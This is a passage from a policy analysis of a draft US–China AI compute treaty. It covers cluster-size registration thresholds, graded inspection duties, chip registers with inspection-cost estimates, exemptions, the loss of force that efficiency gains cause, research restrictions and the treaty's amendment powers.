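The draft's Appendix C covers the politics and has no chip counts or dates. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration, then exchange confidential yearly reports that include the locations and capacities of data centres. They would then negotiate limits and test ways to verify them, reaching the full agreement only in the fourth of six stages. Scher and colleagues call this a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation. Each government would get a list of the other's important sites from the early exchanges, before either had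 accepted any limits. Anyone who wanted to stockpile chips would also have a long warning, a risk Barnett raises.

### An example with three levels of duty

The MIRI draft already lets verification vary with how likely a site is to do AI work and how sensitive it is for national security. Size matters mainly for relocation, which the draft requires for clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents but usually not for those above 10,000. A graded treaty would give the smallest clusters the lightest duties, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention sets separate thresholds for declaration and inspection.

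The next table shows how this might work. It uses the same assumed distribution of clusters that gave 14,000 registrants at a threshold of 16, so the numbers of owners are only illustrative.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Duty | Owners | Share of world AI compute | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 to 100 | Short yearly declaration, with visits to 2% of sites | 11,000 | 2% | 4 months to 2 years |
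| 100 to 1,000 | Quarterly declaration, with one visit a year on a random day | 2,200 | 3% | 12 days to 4 months |
| Over 1,000 | Continuous monitoring | 460 | 94% | Under 12 days |

Inspectors would continuously monitor 94% of the world's AI compute while dealing with 460 owners instead of 14,000. If each owner in the two lower rows has one site and a visit takes four inspector-days, the visits would require about 48 full-time inspectors, compared with about 260 to visit every one of those sites once a year.

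The middle level is the weak point because a cluster of 390 H100s reaches the cap in about 30 days, so a single visit on a random day of the year has only an 8% chance of falling during the run. Inspectors would need evidence they could check afterwards, such as tamper-proof records of power use and network traffic, or a list of past jobs so they could re-run a sample. Under a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP, the same cluster would need 300 days, and the chance would rise to 82%. Inspectors could therefore rely more on occasional visits if the cap were higher.

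Several thresholds also give owners a reason to stay just below each one. A firm with 95 chips might rent its next ten from a cloud company, which would do no harm, or put them in another building under a subsidiary's name. The ban on splitting clusters and the memory limit would both have to apply at every threshold. At 80 GB per H100, the memory limit would be 8,000 GB for a threshold of 100 chips and 80,000 GB for 1,000.

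Random visits check only clusters that somebody has declared, so grading the duties does not help inspectors find hidden ones.

### Recording every chip

A register of individual chips would make cluster size matter less, because splitting chips among many sites would not remove them from the records.

Al Ramiah and colleagues would register each high-performance chip when it is made, then log its owners, declared use and transfers in a tamper-resistant database. Manufacturers already tag advanced AI chips with unique numbers that are relatively hard to remove, according to Asterisk's *How We Can Regulate AI*, and fewer than two dozen facilities can make such chips. Scher and Thiergart rate a register of chip owners and locations as highly feasible and think it would take less than a year.

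Tracking chips after the first sale is harder than registering them at manufacture. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studied a US chip register, found that registration at manufacture would need only two or three American vendors to comply. To require reports of resales between foreign companies, the United States would have to extend its export laws drastically, and the group expected allies to object. A treaty would avoid part of this problem because each member would require its own companies to report resales.

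Checking the records need not be expensive. CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) proposed that US officials inspect randomly chosen chips, with the number of inspections given by this formula:

inspections = ln(1 − confidence) ÷ ln(1 − missing chips ÷ all chips)

If 10,000 of a million exported chips had gone missing, 229 inspections would give 90% confidence of detecting the loss. CNAS, a Washington think tank, estimated that each inspection would cost $200, on top of fixed costs of about $10.8 million a year, which would cover enough staff to handle 30,000 inspections.

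The world had 20.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If we treat each as one chip, the formula gives about 14,500 inspections for a 90% chance of noticing that 3,200 chips, enough for 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, were missing. Two such rounds of inspections a year would cost about $17 million. Noticing 320 missing chips would take ten times as many inspections, and noticing 16 would take 2.9 million. Random checks could therefore guard cheaply against a large secret run, however many sites it used, but not against one small cluster.

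CNAS's cheapest method, in which owners mail the chosen chip to a nearby US office, would not work for a treaty. It is meant to show that nobody has smuggled the chip to a distant country, but a government hiding chips on its own territory could mail the chosen one from the secret site.

Inspectors would have to visit the sites instead. In *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, Grunewald estimates that about 70 visits a month per million chips would give a 95% chance of detecting a random chip's diversion within six months. This would cost about $2.5 million a year per million chips, or roughly $50 million for the world's stock. Grunewald assumes that auditors visit large sites more often, so they would be less likely to notice a chip missing from a small cluster.

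Recording new sales also leaves out chips already sold, including smuggled ones. For the next generation of chips, Barnett suggests built-in location checks that the owner cannot switch off.

US legislators are considering a weaker version, the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to verify the location of exported AI chips through inspections, company statements or signals from the chips themselves. In November 2026 it was one of three chip-security bills that Congress might add to the annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association had said the tracking requirements might be infeasible, but a sponsor of the bill said Nvidia's representatives had told him they could do it.

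In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the bill allows "periodic" audits, which owners could prepare for, instead of requiring random ones. For a treaty, the larger problem is that the bill covers only chips abroad, so China would learn nothing from it about chips in the United States.

Registering every chip would also intrude on more people's privacy than registering clusters. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* suggests tracking only certain chips or volumes, which is another form of threshold. CNAS suggests exempting purchases of eight or fewer chips, as long as they remain a small part of the market.

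### Exemptions and shared facilities

The MIRI draft allows exemptions based on the purpose of the training, not on who owns the cluster. The Coalition Technical Body may authorise runs for purposes such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations, even above the training cap if it supervises them. A hospital with such permission would still have to register its cluster.

Drafters could exempt universities, but many small exemptions can together let through a large number of chips. US export rules have included an exemption that let each firm import 1,700 H100-equivalents a year without a licence, with no limit per country. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* called this exemption probably the weakest part of the controls, because smugglers can set up shell companies within days for a few thousand dollars. It proposed a limit of 200 per firm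 in the riskier destinations. Even under that limit, 16 shell companies could import 3,200 chips.

A quota for each country would close that gap, but a safe quota would be too small to help many universities. If exempt chips must not jointly perform more than 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, a country could exempt at most about 320 H100s. That is enough for 20 laboratories with 16 each, and the United States has well over a hundred research universities. A government that intended to cheat could also choose which laboratories received the exemption.

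Shared facilities avoid this problem because the chips stay under monitoring. Barnett recommends that governments limit direct sales to small buyers and promote cloud access instead, even before any treaty exists. Shared facilities would not help laboratories that need chips beside an instrument, and they would require a lot of construction. The clusters of 16 to 100 H100-equivalents in the three-level example would together draw about 570 megawatts before cooling, which their owners already supply, but in thousands of separate buildings.

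Besides subsidising storage, governments could offer laboratories more computing time than their own chips provide. Many academics would probably prefer that to an exemption from paperwork.

### Why a fixed threshold loses force

The next table applies the yearly gains in training efficiency that Barnett cites, from 3 to 60 times, to a threshold of 16 chips.

| Years since the start | 16 chips match this many at the start, at 3 times a year | Threshold that keeps the original protection | 16 chips match this many at the start, at 60 times a year |
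|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 1 | 48 | 5.3 | 960 |
| 2 | 144 | 1.8 | 57,600 |
| 3 | 432 | 0.6 | 3.5 million |

Even at the slow rate, a threshold that kept up would fall below a single H100 in the third year. It would reach the capacity of an ordinary home computer in about four years at the slow rate and about one year at the fast rate. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try.

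Even at the slower rate, the first year's loss has already happened, since the drafters published their figure of 16 in November 2025.

Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of progress. One such discovery could leave a threshold badly out of date even if the treaty agency revised it every year.

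### How research restrictions would help

The draft therefore restricts research as well as chips. Article VIII covers work that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with methods for training across unmonitored sites and designs for better AI chips. It does not restrict research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or materials science, unless that research advances general abilities. Governments could begin by restricting funding and publication, since most researchers want to keep legal jobs. If these measures held progress to 20% a year, 16 chips would match only 28 used today after three years, and about 100 after ten.

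For training runs above 10²² FLOP, inspectors would allow only techniques on an approved list. MIRI expects this to keep newly invented methods out of monitored runs. The list would not affect smaller experiments on unregistered chips, so governments would have to rely on interviews, whistleblowers and checks on where researchers are employed to find forbidden work there.

The number of people to watch is manageable for now. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. But Barnett warns that restrictions on human researchers would be far less effective if AI systems could do the research. Secret state programmes are another difficulty, since a government that keeps inspectors out of its military data centres may also keep them away from its researchers. In these cases, a low threshold alone would gain only a few years, or a few months at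 the faster rates of progress.

### Small clusters that run existing models

A threshold based on training requirements works only as long as nobody has trained a dangerous model. Developers may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but as Barnett pointed out in August 2026, they can run it on only a few chips. Once a catastrophically dangerous model existed, governments would have to control even clusters just large enough to run it. Barnett also counts models as catastrophically dangerous if they could do, or could be modified to do, much of the work of building a dangerous successor.

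The weights of the largest open models, meaning the numbers that training produces, take up about 1 terabyte. The MIRI draft lets an owner keep 1,280 GB of accelerator memory unregistered, the amount in 16 H100s, so one of these models could just fit on an unregistered cluster. Twelve H100s have 960 GB, which is slightly too little, but lowering the threshold to 12 would not reliably prevent this because developers can compress models.

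Deleting the model would not restore the old situation. During training, developers spread copies across many chips and save intermediate versions, and someone may have taken a copy before inspectors arrived. Barnett describes verified deletion as an unsolved problem. If the developer had published the weights, it could become effectively impossible to stop people from running the model.

Inspectors would then have to check what chips were running as well as what they were training. They could look for forbidden work, such as weapons design or AI research, or verify that chips ran only approved models. Either approach would require monitoring much smaller clusters. This is a strong argument for making a treaty early, but it gives little support to any particular chip count, because a threshold of 16 chips would be too high once a dangerous model could run on eight.

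### Who may change the threshold

Under Article III of the MIRI draft, the Director-General, who heads the Technical Body, can change the cluster-size threshold immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change expires after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it, so either the United States or China could block a lasting change.

For less urgent changes, the Technical Body can propose new technical definitions, and any council member can veto them. Tests of models trained under the treaty would help the Technical Body judge whether the threshold had become too high. Other member states can recommend amendments but can't vote on them. They would attend a review conference every three years. At the slower estimate of progress, training would become 27 times as efficient between conferences.

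The veto protects the treaty from a government that wants to loosen it for short-term reasons. It also lets a government with something to hide in small clusters stop the threshold from falling. The emergency power can bypass the veto for only a month, and the text does not expressly limit that power to lowering the threshold. Negotiators should add that limit, since an emergency is unlikely to require allowing more unregistered chips.

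The draft also has no grace period for owners who come under the rules after a change. States have 120 days to register clusters when the treaty begins. But if the Director-General later cut the threshold to 8, a country could be in breach the next day because one of its laboratories had ten H100s. Moving those chips requires 14 days' notice. If the council then rejected the change, the laboratory might have packed up its machines unnecessarily.

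### How much notice owners need

Owners use chips for several years, so a threshold that might change at any time makes it risky for a small laboratory to spend $500,000 on them. Frequent changes also make rules hard to follow. In May 2025 the US government announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, a set of chip export controls that it had never enforced. The rule remained in the regulations until November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) removed it. The same document imposed new licence requirements that took effect on the day of publication, and invited comments afterwards.

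A treaty agency sometimes needs to change the threshold quickly. If researchers discovered how to train a dangerous model on ten chips, six months' notice would give a violator time to train it. But the agency would make most changes in response to gradual progress, and could announce them well in advance.

Graded duties would make such changes easier. The agency could keep the declaration threshold at 16 and lower the threshold for continuous monitoring from 1,000 to, say, 300 as training became more efficient. It would already know which owners were affected and could tell them when monitoring would begin. Lowering the declaration threshold would take longer, because officials would first have to find owners who had never registered.

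The treaty could limit emergency orders to measures that are easy to undo. The Director-General could order owners to stop training and leave their chips where they are for 30 days while the council decides. Relocation could wait until the council approved the change.
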